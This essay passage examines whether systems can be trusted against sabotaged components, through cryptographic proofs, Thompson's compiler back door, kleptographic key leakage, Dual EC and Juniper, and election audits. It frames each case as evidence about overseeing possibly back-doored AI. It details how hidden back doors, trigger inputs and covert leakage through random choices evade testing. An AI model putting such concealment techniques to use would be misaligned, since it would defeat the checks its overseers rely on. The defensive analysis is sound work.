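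*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that some weakening is unavoidable without an honest majority. Suppose two people flip a fair coin by exchanging messages over r rounds. If one quits early, the other must still settle on heads or tails using the messages so far. The results they would settle on are independent before the first message and normally match by the end, so at some point one of them must know something about the outcome that the other does not.

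A cheat can exploit this just by choosing when to quit. Before sending a message in some round, the cheat works out what the result would be at that point. If it is the one the cheat wants, the cheat sends the message and quits in the next round, and otherwise quits immediately. Cleve considers 4r + 1 strategies of this general kind. If honest participants agree with probability ½ + ε, at least one of the strategies shifts the victim's coin away from 50% by at least:

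ε / (4r + 1)

If honest participants always agree, ε is ½. In a ten-round protocol, a cheating participant can then shift the odds by at least 1.2 percentage points, and reducing the shift to one in a million would take about 125,000 rounds. Stronger encryption does not help, because the cheating does not involve breaking encryption. The result extends to larger groups in which half the members are corrupt, since each half can be treated as a single participant.

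### What the proofs leave out

A participant can lie about their own input. If two people use a secure protocol to find out who earns more, either can enter a falsely high salary and then follow every rule. The security proof does not rule this out, because the same lie would fool a trusted referee. Designers can require a third party, such as an employer, to sign each input, but then they have to trust that party. The result may also reveal more than people expect. Two people who securely compute their average salary can each work out what the other earns.

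Many of the proofs also depend on a mathematical problem being hard, which usually means only that nobody has yet found a fast way to solve it. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list cases in which somebody later found one. The designers of one encryption scheme claimed that breaking it would take at least about 2⁸⁰ steps, but other researchers recovered the private keys for two recommended settings in 5 minutes and 30 minutes. Koblitz and Menezes worry most about specialised problems invented for a particular proof, because few people have reason to study them.

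A correct proof may describe a slightly different system from the one people use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, and they use these points to agree on a secret key. Both then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it by intercepting the points and changing both y-coordinates to zero. The devices calculated the six digits from the x-coordinates alone, so the numbers still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of zero. Lindell had assumed that the whole of each point went into the calculation, in which case the two numbers would almost certainly have differed.

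Security proofs for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, have more than once omitted details that attacks later exploited. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that the protocol's method of encryption was secure, but his proof left out the padding that fills messages up to a fixed length. Two years later, other researchers found that an attacker could read parts of a message by learning whether a server had rejected an altered copy because of its padding or for another reason. The designers changed the protocol in 2006. A new proof in 2011 relied on the assumption that servers do not reveal why they reject a message. In 2013, researchers extracted that information from small differences in servers' response times.

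These were honest mistakes, but a saboteur could deliberately create the same kind of gap between the proof and the code.

A definition of security can be too narrow for a later use. The standard definition for digital signatures dates from 1984 and requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature. It does not rule out Bob creating his own key under which Alice's existing signature also counts as his. This mattered little until people proposed uses such as online lotteries, where Bob could claim Alice's winning ticket. In 2015, somebody found a flaw of this kind in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The flaw would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website, but the designers fixed it before release.

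### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes began their criticism in 2004 with *Another look at "provable security"*, which argued that theorems and proofs were often of limited relevance to cryptography and led to confusing papers. They prefer to call a security proof an "argument", because outsiders take "proof" to mean that the matter is certain and too technical to question, and a practitioner may then stop looking for weaknesses.

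Oded Goldreich, who helped prove the 1987 result, argues in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that rigorous proof matters more in cryptography than in any other field. Attackers act after the designer has finished and look for something the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition about likely attacks is worth very little. Designers can justify assumptions only about attackers' computing power, not about their strategy.

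Goldreich blames the failures on bad definitions. Suppose a designer defines secure encryption to mean that nobody can work out the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted provably satisfies this definition. Goldreich thinks errors in proofs are a reason to take more care, not to give up on proofs. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a 2007 blog post replying to Koblitz, adds that lacking a proof hardly makes a statement more likely to be true.

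Other theorists had more sympathy for the critics. The blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) said Koblitz had made some serious points, and described a colleague of the blogger's who was trying to prove an operating system secure. The blogger showed him that his formula was true of any function, so proving it would have revealed nothing about the system. The colleague was not embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula.

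Goldreich is surely right that intuition is a poor substitute for proof when the adversary is intelligent. By 2019, Koblitz and Menezes also acknowledged that proofs rule out whole categories of attack and force designers to be precise. The remaining dispute is over how much confidence a proof should give someone deciding whether to use a system. The critics have the better evidence here, because Bluetooth and TLS both had proofs and attackers could still break them. More careful proofs in the future would not help people who rely on the current version.

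### OCB2

The security proof for OCB2 was itself wrong, unlike the proofs in the Bluetooth and TLS cases, which were about the wrong model. OCB2 encrypts messages so that the recipient can also detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with the proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009.

Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one suitable message could forge another that the recipient would accept as genuine. They had been rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes when they noticed what looked like a tiny gap. They believed OCB2 was secure, so they tried to repair the proof, and after several failures they found the attack instead. About two weeks later, another researcher found an attack on the secrecy of messages. Three days after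 that, Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, showed how to recover their full contents.

OCB2 uses a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, and one part of the procedure violated them. The underlying cipher was not at fault, and two other versions, OCB1 and OCB3, were unaffected. Inoue, Minematsu and others later proposed a repair with a new proof, while ISO moved to withdraw OCB2.

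The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", which seems fair given that the standard had been public for 14 years. A computer-checked proof would presumably have exposed the mistake, since the software would have rejected a step that ignored the restrictions. Such a proof would not have helped with Bluetooth unless someone had also noticed that the devices used a different calculation from the one in the proof.

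### Answers to the four questions

Cryptographers describe the adversary's powers more exactly than anyone in the earlier cases. They state how many participants it controls, whether it can corrupt more of them while the protocol runs, how much computing power it has and which messages it can read. The weakness of this approach is that they can omit a power, such as the ability to time a server's responses.

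The claim holds for every strategy open to dishonest participants with those powers. Any chance of failure comes from the honest participants' random choices, and they can make it as small as they like by adding rounds or lengthening keys. The exception is the chance that somebody finds a fast solution to the hard problem, which nobody has quantified.

Outsiders can read the proofs. Honest participants don't have to trust a suspect about anything except the suspect's own input, but they do have to trust their own devices and software. OCB2 also shows that a public proof can go a long time without anyone checking it closely enough.

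Cryptography is weakest at accepting the remaining risk. When ISO standardised OCB2, no accountable person had to state how likely the proof was to be wrong or who would be harmed if it was. Companies can generally deploy a protocol with no proof. So although cryptographers routinely provide assurance against hostile participants, this case is weaker evidence than the nuclear rules that anyone requires it.

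Cryptography counts more against the critics' narrowest claim, which concerns a part whose aims are unknown and which may be present in every copy. The proofs assume nothing about what the adversary wants, and some of them protect an honest participant even when all the others are corrupt. Goldreich and colleagues point out that the guarantee is empty if every participant is corrupt, because there is nobody left to protect. The guarantee also covers only calculations that people can specify exactly. An AI model's opinion is an input to the calculation, and the model can misreport it without breaking any rule of the protocol.

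## Sabotaged encryption standards and compilers

A cryptographic proof protects honest participants only if their own software has not been sabotaged. Whoever writes that software, or the standard it follows, can turn it against its users. Compilers and encryption programs are attractive targets because a compiler can corrupt every program it produces and an encryption program handles the keys that protect everything else.

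### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable, the machine instructions a computer runs. Security reviewers usually read the source code and assume the executable matches it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can break that assumption without leaving a trace in any source code.

Programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to compile each new version. This lets information pass from one executable to the next without appearing in the source code. Thompson's harmless example is "\v", which C programmers write to mean a vertical tab, character 11. To add the symbol to the language, a programmer puts the number 11 in the compiler's source code, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the installed compiler will translate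 it correctly. Every later compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, even though the source code no longer contains it.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used the same trick to plant a back door:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the source code of the Unix login program and makes the compiled version accept a secret password as well as the user's own.
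2. Add code that recognises the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the compiled version. (This is possible because a program can contain a full description of itself.)
3. Compile the altered source code and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source code.

Anyone who now compiles the clean source code with the installed compiler gets another compiler with the same back door. Every login program it compiles accepts Thompson's password.

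Testing is unlikely to find the backdoor. If the password is eight random letters, a tester who tries a million passwords has about one chance in 209,000 of hitting it. A common test for compiler errors is to recompile the compiler with itself and check that nothing changes, but the corrupted compiler passes this test because it reproduces itself exactly. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson also altered the tool that programmers would have used to inspect the executable.

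Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and Wheeler says that nobody detected it. But thaliaarchi writes in *Trusting Trust*, a page of online notes, that somebody noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, which would mean that a bug in the back door exposed the attack.

### Compiling twice to expose the back door

David A. Wheeler's method requires a second compiler, which may be slow and basic, and which should have nothing to do with the suspect one. Call the suspect executable A, its source code S and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A's makers claim to have produced it by compiling S with an earlier executable that they had also compiled from S. The tester then does the following:

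1. Compile S with T. The result, X, is a compiler that behaves as S specifies.
2. Compile S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If c(S, T) means the result of compiling S with T, the test is whether:

c(S, c(S, T)) = A

X will not match A, since two compilers almost never produce the same machine code from the same source, but the programs they produce should behave alike. In Wheeler's example, two compilers translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 differently, but both versions must print 4. X and a clean A are likewise two translations of S, so they must produce identical executables when given S as input. If A contains Thompson's back door and T does not, Y will be clean and will not match A.

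If A's makers compiled it with a different parent compiler, the tester compiles the parent's source code in the first step and A's source code in the second.

Wheeler proved that a match means that A does what its source code says, under these main assumptions:

- T contains no sabotage that affects the compilation of this particular source code. It may be malicious in other ways.
- T interprets the programming language as the source code requires.
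- The compiler that S describes always gives the same output for the same input, with no random choices or time stamps.
- The tester can trust the computer and the comparison tool, and has examined the copy of A that people actually run.

People still have to read the source code, because a match would also occur if the source itself contained the back door. A mismatch shows only that some assumption was false, which could mean sabotage or an ordinary bug.

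Wheeler tried double-compiling on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler and its uncorrupted version produced identical machine code for a program that calculates factorials, so comparing that output did not reveal the corruption. Double-compiling reproduced the uncorrupted compiler exactly and exposed the corrupted one.

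The method depends on T being independent of A, but Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that programmers might make matching mistakes by accident but would be very unlikely to write the same self-reproducing back door that way. A saboteur could still corrupt both compilers on purpose, but must do so before learning which second compiler the defender will choose. The defender can also write a compiler and keep it secret, or repeat the test with several compilers. To evade the repeated tests, the saboteur must have planted the same back door in every compiler, whereas a saboteur facing a majority vote needs to corrupt only half.

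### How encryption can leak its own key

Adam Young and Moti Yung introduced kleptography in 1996. They studied sealed cryptographic devices that leak their users' keys to the manufacturer while producing output that looks exactly like an untampered device's. A manufacturer can encrypt the leak with a public key stored in the device. Someone who takes the device apart will discover the sabotage but cannot read the leaked keys, because only the manufacturer has the matching private key.

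Some cryptographers thought this far-fetched until 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, then worked out how much a sabotaged encryption program could leak without detection. (Phillip Rogaway also designed OCB2.)

Many encryption methods attach a fresh random number to each message so that identical messages look different once encrypted. The number travels unencrypted, and nobody can tell from looking at it whether the program chose it at random. In the simplest attack, the program encrypts the user's key under the saboteur's key and sends the result in place of the random number. A saboteur who intercepts that message can recover the user's key and read everything encrypted with it. But if the program restarts and repeats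 the attack, the same "random" number appears twice, which could arouse suspicion.

A more careful program leaks one bit of the key at a time. For a 128-bit key and a 128-bit random number, it combines one bit of the key, seven bits giving that bit's position and 120 random bits, then encrypts the block under the saboteur's key and uses the result as the random number. The numbers never noticeably repeat, and the saboteur can expect to have the full key after about 600 to 700 messages.

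The program can still leak the key when the random number is hidden inside the encryption. It can encrypt a message, apply a secret yes-or-no function to the result, and try again with new randomness until the answer matches the next bit of the key. This takes about two attempts per message and leaks a 128-bit key in 128 messages.

Bellare and colleagues proved that even users who know their own keys cannot detect this attack from the messages. If the program has d possible random values to choose from, then a test that examines q messages can beat guesswork by at most about:

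q / 2^d

Seven bits of randomness give d = 128. A test of a million messages then has an advantage of about 3 × 10⁻³³, provided that it cannot distinguish the saboteur's secret function from a random one. Honest and sabotaged programs pass with almost exactly the same probability, so passing barely changes the odds of sabotage.

### Taking the choice away

A program that can choose among N acceptable encryptions of a message can use the choice to send up to log₂ N bits of information. If the program can freely choose a 128-bit number, N is 2¹²⁸ and a single message can carry a 128-bit key. If only one encryption is acceptable, the program can't send any information this way, because log₂ 1 = 0.

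Bellare and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for unique-ciphertext schemes, in which the recipient's software accepts at most one encryption of a given message at each point in the conversation. The sender and recipient both count the messages, and the count replaces the random number, so repeated messages still look different when encrypted. If a sabotaged program must produce messages that decrypt correctly, it has to send exactly what an unsabotaged program would. The saboteur therefore can't tell the two apart any better than by guessing, even with the secret key built into the sabotaged version.

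If the recipient would accept more than one encryption of the same message, a saboteur can send a signal by choosing among them, even when the honest sender makes no random choices.

Removing randomness helps here because a suspect program can use its supposedly random choices to cheat. Nuclear inspectors can use randomness to catch cheating because they make the random choices themselves, which limits what the plant operator can get away with.

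The theorem has a narrow scope. A sabotaged program could still leak the key through tiny delays between messages, or through random numbers elsewhere in the protocol. The theorem also assumes that every sabotaged message decrypts correctly, which Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering think severely understates the saboteur's abilities (*A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, 2015). A program might send the raw key only when it encounters a secret trigger phrase, just as Thompson's login program misbehaved only for one password. That message would fail to decrypt, but anyone who noticed would see what looked like a glitch.

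In *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, Armour and Poettering instead attack the recipient's software, which can leak information through the messages it rejects. Colombo and Vizár (2025) consider a saboteur who can also steal keys from the device by another route, and prove that no encryption scheme alone can withstand both attacks.

### Dual EC

Computers generate most of their "random" numbers by calculation. They start from a secret number, called the state, and repeatedly compute an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output, including secret keys.

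In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four such generators. One of them, Dual EC, used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can add points on such a curve, so sQ means Q added to itself s times. Computing sQ from s and Q is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from the result. With x(·) for a point's first coordinate, each step works roughly like this:

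output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

new state = x(sP)

Suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Multiplying the output point by d therefore reveals the next state. The attacker has to guess the 16 missing bits, but there are only 65,536 possibilities, and the attacker can identify the right one with a little more output. Whoever chose Q could have picked d first and calculated Q to match.

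Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, presented at a cryptography conference in 2007. When they replaced Q with a point for which they knew d, 32 bytes of output were always enough to find the state. They said the standard did not explain where Q had come from, so nobody could tell whether its designer knew d, but they were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a back door. They suggested discarding more of each output and generating a new random Q for each use.

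The designers were at the NSA, according to *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a set of slides by the NIST cryptographer Kelsey. Members of the standards committee had raised the problem before 2007, but it "didn't seem like a real threat", and at least one company had already built a product with the original points. The obvious solution was to replace them with points chosen by a public procedure that left no room to pick d first, but the committee only allowed companies to generate their own points that way. As far as NIST knew, no company did so.

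In September 2013, news reports based on Snowden's documents strongly implied that the NSA had planted a back door in Dual EC. NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the loss of public confidence. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version of the standard.

### The changed constant at Juniper

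Juniper Networks used Dual EC in equipment for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. In December 2015, the company announced that it had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt this traffic. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened from old versions of the software.

Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with its own Q. The software was supposed to feed the output into a second generator so that nobody outside would see it. But two parts of the program shared a loop counter, which had already passed its limit when the second generator was due to run, so the program skipped that generator. At the start of each connection, the device also sent a random number unencrypted. The same release lengthened this number from 20 bytes to 32, which is enough for an attack that needs about 26.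 Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could therefore have decrypted traffic, although Checkoway and colleagues could not tell whether anyone did.

In 2012, an intruder replaced Q in Juniper's software with a different point and changed the stored answer that the device checked its generator against, so the self-test still passed. Juniper shipped the altered software for about three years. In 2013, after the news about Dual EC, the company assured customers that they were safe because it used its own Q and a second generator. The software already contained the intruder's Q by then, and the second generator had not been running since 2008.

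Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q and decrypted its connections. They found no way anyone could have detected the swap from the output. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the second generator never ran. In contrast, researchers had found an accidental flaw in the random number generator in Debian Linux by observing its output.

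The intruder exploited an existing weakness. Juniper has refused to explain why it chose Dual EC or how it generated the original Q, and its first fix only restored that Q.

### Filtering or splitting the suspect program

Users cannot always switch to encryption that makes no random choices. In 2015, Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed placing a second machine, a "reverse firewall", between a suspect computer and the network. The firewall would replace the computer's random choices with its own.

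ElGamal encryption shows how this can work. To send a message m, the computer picks a random r and sends two numbers:

(g^r, m × h^r)

Here g is a public constant and h is the recipient's public key. A sabotaged computer can leak information through its choice of r. The firewall picks its own random t, then multiplies the first number by g^t and the second by h^t:

(g^(r+t), m × h^(r+t))

The recipient can decrypt this as usual, but r + t is random no matter how the computer chose r. The firewall needs no secret keys and cannot read the message. If the firewall is hostile and the computer is honest, the firewall can do little more than any other attacker on the network. As with a two-person rule, one honest machine is enough, but the arrangement fails if the same saboteur supplied both. It also requires encryption whose randomness outsiders can refresh, and the computer may still be able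 to leak information through the timing of its messages.

In *Cliptography* (2015), Russell, Tang and colleagues divide the suspect program into parts. One part supplies random bits, a hash function scrambles them, and a second part turns the result into a key by a fixed rule. Because the second part should always give the same output for the same input, testers can compare its outputs with a trusted copy's. If it gave a wrong answer for one input in 1,000, its chance of passing 10,000 random comparisons would be less than one in 20,000. It might still give wrong answers on much rarer inputs, but the scrambling makes it hard for the first part to be designed to produce one of those.

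*Cliptography* uses this approach to describe digital signatures that nobody can forge even if a saboteur supplied every algorithm, including the one that generates keys. If the random bits came from a single source, a saboteur could still make it redraw them until the hash function's output leaked information, so a later design by the same group combines two sources that cannot communicate. Users must trust that the parts are isolated from each other, that the hash function scrambles its input well, and that the small program connecting the parts has not been sabotaged.

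### Why comparison succeeds where testing fails

An ordinary test checks whether a program's output is acceptable. Thompson's back door passes because testers never try the one input that triggers it, so more tests would in principle help a little. A kleptographic program passes because all its outputs are acceptable. It leaks information through which one it picks, so more tests barely help.

Double-compiling and unique-ciphertext encryption both allow only one correct output, so a simple comparison can expose any deviation. This works only if the task has exactly one right answer or designers can rewrite it to have one. The comparison must also use something the saboteur does not control. Juniper's self-test was useless because it did not meet this condition.

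### Whether these arguments close

Bellare and colleagues state precisely what the saboteur may do, though critics found that they left out some of the saboteur's options. Wheeler assumes that the suspect compiler may be corrupted in any way, but that the second compiler, used to test it, has no corruption that would affect the test. The committee behind Dual EC apparently had no written threat model that treated the standard's own designers as possible adversaries, even though its members had noticed what those designers could do.

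Within their limits, both defences work against every strategy the suspect might use, and neither requires estimating how likely the suspect is to misbehave. But no one can calculate the chance that somebody has sabotaged the second compiler in the same way. Wheeler compares a successful test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, which seems right, since each extra compiler adds evidence.

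Anyone with the source code and another compiler can repeat Wheeler's test without trusting the maker of the suspect compiler. Testers using a corrupted computer might see a clean copy of the compiler while the computer runs a different one, but they can switch it off and read its disk on another machine. Users of Dual EC had no comparable way to find out whether anyone knew d.

The remaining risk was accepted on poor grounds. The committee dismissed the danger without telling users how much they were relying on the NSA, and certification gave Juniper's customers unjustified confidence. Wheeler suggested in 2009 that governments could require compilers that outsiders can double-compile, which implies that they were not yet requiring them. These cases therefore add little evidence that anyone requires assurance against an internal adversary.

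They do weaken the critics' narrowest claim, which concerns a part that has unknown aims and may be present in every copy. Double-compiling would expose a back door even if every installed copy of a compiler contained it and nobody knew what the saboteur wanted. However, the method needs readable source code that specifies exactly what the program should do. Neural networks have no such code, and people can plant back doors in them too.

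## Auditing elections without trusting the voting machines

Double-compiling can show that a program matches its source code, but somebody still has to read the source code and judge whether it is malicious. Election auditors can check the announced winner against the paper ballots without examining the voting software at all. A good audit will probably detect a wrong winner even if a saboteur has corrupted every voting machine in a state.

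### Software independence

Some voting machines store votes only in electronic memory. Nobody can audit such a machine properly, because its software wrote the only record of what the voters chose, and a recount would produce the same numbers.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a rule that would exclude these machines. In a software-independent voting system, an undetected fault or alteration in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome. The software may even report the wrong winner, as long as the error leaves evidence that somebody can find.

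Rivest (2008) suggests a test for whether a voting system depends on its software. The system fails if someone who secretly replaced all the software in its machines could then change the winner without fear of detection. A paperless touchscreen machine fails this test, while a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because people can still count the ballots themselves. An electronic poll book, which records who has turned up to vote, fails if it leaves no paper record, since nobody could then check how many ballots there ought to be.

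Rivest calls a system "strongly" software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. Hand-marked ballots usually allow this.

Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". A mathematician who runs an AI-written proof through a proof checker applies much the same principle. Rivest also considers testing some machines with known votes on election day, but malicious code might detect the test and count correctly until it ended. Officials could instead run two vendors' systems side by side, but this would be difficult to arrange, and the result would still depend on software.

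The committee that drafts voluntary US guidelines for voting systems narrowly rejected a rule requiring software independence in December 2006. One member argued that all systems needed equal scrutiny, an argument that Benlog's *A Real Shame* (2006) called a cop-out. The committee recommended the rule the following year.

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that the rule does not identify what people should trust instead of software. In *Risk-limiting Audits*, Bernhard lists assumptions behind audits of paper ballots, including that the ballots reflect what voters wanted, that the collection of ballots is complete and correct, and that a full hand count would find the true winner. Auditors who check only a sample must also choose it by a random draw that nobody can predict or rig.

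### What the risk limit means

A risk-limiting audit starts with a random sample of ballots. Auditors keep adding to the sample until they have strong evidence that the announced winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The statistician Philip Stark published the first paper on the method in 2008.

Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the announced outcome is wrong. The limit applies whether the error comes from sabotage, bugs or broken scanners. With a limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of triggering a full hand count, whose result then replaces the announced one. The audit cannot overturn a correct outcome unless the hand count itself is wrong.

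The limit is the maximum chance that the audit will confirm a wrong outcome, which differs from the chance that a confirmed outcome is wrong. An audit with a 5% limit always confirms a correct outcome in the end, and confirms a wrong one at most one time in 20. If an observer puts the chance of a wrong outcome at one in ten before the audit, they should put it at no more than about one in 180 after the audit confirms the outcome.

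### Sixty-one ballots or six hundred

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 55,000 votes for Alice and 45,000 for Bob. Alice's margin is 10 percentage points, and the risk limit is 5%.

In a comparison audit, the scanner has stored a record of how it read each ballot. Auditors check that these records add up to the announced totals, then draw ballots at random and compare each one with its record. If Alice did not really win, the records must overstate her lead by at least 10,000 votes. A single wrong record can overstate it by at most two, by turning a vote for Bob into a vote for Alice. At least 5,000 records, or 5% of the total, must therefore be wrong, and the chance that n randomly chosen ballots all match their records is at most:

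0.95^n

This falls below 5% at 59 ballots. In practice, auditors allow for slightly larger errors, so that one badly misread ballot will not force them into a full count. With the padding that *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, uses in its examples, the condition becomes:

(1 − 0.05/1.03905)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 60.7

The auditors check 61 ballots and stop if all of them match. If one is a vote for Bob that the scanner recorded for Alice, they can stop after 128 ballots if they find no other errors.

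Many voting systems cannot supply a record for each ballot. Auditors can then use a polling audit, which looks only at how the sampled ballots divide between the candidates. Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob 55% to 45%. In a simple version of Lindeman and Stark's method, auditors start with a score of 1 and multiply it by twice the candidate's reported share for each sampled ballot, which is 1.1 for a ballot for Alice and 0.9 for a ballot for Bob. They stop if the score reaches 20.

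If the race were really tied, each ballot would be equally likely to raise or lower the score by 10%. The score would behave like a gambler's stake in a fair game, which has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. If Bob had won, the chance would be even smaller. If the reported shares are correct, the score grows by about 0.5% per ballot and typically takes about 600 ballots to reach 20. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) gives the same average.

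Polling takes longer because chance affects the sample so much. In a tied race, Alice would still get at least 55 votes in a sample of 100 about 18% of the time, so 100 ballots prove little. In a comparison audit, accurate machines produce almost no mismatches, while machines that had reversed the result would produce one in every 20 ballots or more. Halving the margin doubles the work of a comparison audit but quadruples the work of a polling audit. The approximate numbers at a 5% limit are:

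| Margin | Ballots to compare, if all match | Ballots to poll, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 61 | 600 |
| 5% | 120 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 620 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,200 | 6 million |

Polling audits also vary a lot in length. According to *rlacalc*, an online calculator, one in ten audits takes more than twice the average number of ballots, and one in a hundred takes more than four times the average.

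### Drawing the sample in public

A comparison audit works only if officials finalize the machines' records before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will check. Similarly, a nuclear plant's operator must not know in advance which containers inspectors will measure. When Merced County, California, audited its 2011 election, officials posted the records online beforehand so that anyone could see if they changed.

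The Brennan Center's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods in the State of Rhode Island* describes how a trial audit in 2019 selected ballots at random. Observers whose names were drawn from a hat took turns rolling ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number. The last three rolled at the same time so that nobody could manipulate the final digit after seeing all the others. A program then used the number to generate a list of ballots, which anyone with the number and the program can reproduce.

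The software that runs the audit might also be faulty or hostile. In Rhode Island, one part of the software expected a data file to begin with a header and another did not, so the software compared ballots with the wrong records. Because the team had logged all the data, it could correct the mistake and repeat the calculation. Bernhard recommends publishing the software's inputs and outputs so that outsiders can do the same.

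### Colorado, Georgia and Texas

Colorado passed its audit law in 2009 and carried out its first statewide audit in 2017 (Mueller, *Colorado completes November 7 election audit*). The audits cover 63 of the state's 64 counties, and the other one counts its ballots by hand (Boulder County, 2026). In each county, a Democrat and a Republican read the sampled ballots (Gigafact, *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?*, 2026).

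In one Republican primary for governor of Colorado, the winner led by 40,180 votes. The state had 1,073,075 ballot records, including those from other parties' primaries, so the margin for audit purposes was 3.74%. With a 3% risk limit, the Colorado Secretary of State estimated that auditors would need to check 195 ballots statewide. Colorado also used a 3% limit in 2025. Its audit of the November 2026 election found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

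Georgia audits elections by hand-counting whole batches of ballots, which takes far more work than checking individual ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that the state's 2022 audit examined more than 231,000 cards, while a newer method based on individual cards would have needed about 1,300. Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2025 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2025) reports that counties counted 328 batches in 2025 to audit a single contest with a 5% risk limit. The state audited two contests in its May 2026 primary and 20 in November. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that officials hand-counted over a million ballots, and that the count matched the reported results in 99.98% of the places where a voter could have made a choice.

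Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that, according to Texas officials, 16 states already use risk-limiting audits. No state required them in 2012.

One of the contests in the Texas audit was a Senate race that the Democratic candidate won by 12 points. Lara Logan, a former television correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" because it looks at only a fraction of the votes. Her complaint is mistaken. With a 5% risk limit and a 12-point margin, a ballot-polling audit would need about 420 ballots on average, and the total number cast in Texas has almost no effect on that figure. Joe Oltmann, a conservative activist, wanted officials to count the whole race by hand and publish every record of who had held the ballots. He has a better point about custody,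 since no sample can make up for missing or altered ballots.

### Ballots printed by a machine

Some voters choose on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a ballot for them to check and scan. A hostile machine could print the wrong name. An audit would then find that the scanner had read the paper correctly and would confirm the wrong winner.

Rivest's answer is that some voters will read the printout and notice mistakes. The definition of software independence assumes that enough of them do, and Rivest suggests educating voters if that turns out to be false. But *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, a paper on audit statistics, reports that voters evidently leave most printouts unchecked. Voters who do find a mistake can ask for a new ballot, but officials can't tell whether the voter or the machine caused the mistake.

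Suppose machines change 1,000 of 100,000 votes, which can shift the margin by two points. If 5% of the affected voters notice and complain, officials will receive 50 complaints. Honest machines would also produce some complaints, because people press the wrong button. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) identifies a related gap in the original definition of software independence, which does not specify what counts as detecting a change or how to limit false alarms.

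Even if officials concluded that the machines had cheated, they could not recover the lost votes from the paper. Such a system would be software-independent in the weaker sense at best, and officials might have to hold the election again.

The critics are right that auditing these printouts limits only the risk that the announced winner differs from the winner on paper, not the risk of electing the wrong person. Colorado law likewise defines an "incorrect outcome" as one that a full recount would contradict, according to FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits*.

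Officials can reduce the problem by having most voters mark their ballots by hand and keeping the machines for people who need them, such as blind voters. If Alice leads by 10,000 votes and machines printed only 4,000 ballots, they could have added at most 8,000 votes to her lead, which is too few to change the winner.

### Keeping the ballots intact

Somebody could also add, remove or replace ballots between the election and the audit. Lindeman and Stark therefore want a "compliance audit" first, to check that officials followed adequate procedures for protecting the ballots. They warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact.

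Auditors also need a list of where every ballot is, and they should not rely on the voting system for the number of ballots. In Rhode Island, staff checked the scanner's count by weighing the ballots. They also compared the totals with earlier election records and confirmed that one town had 9,021 ballots.

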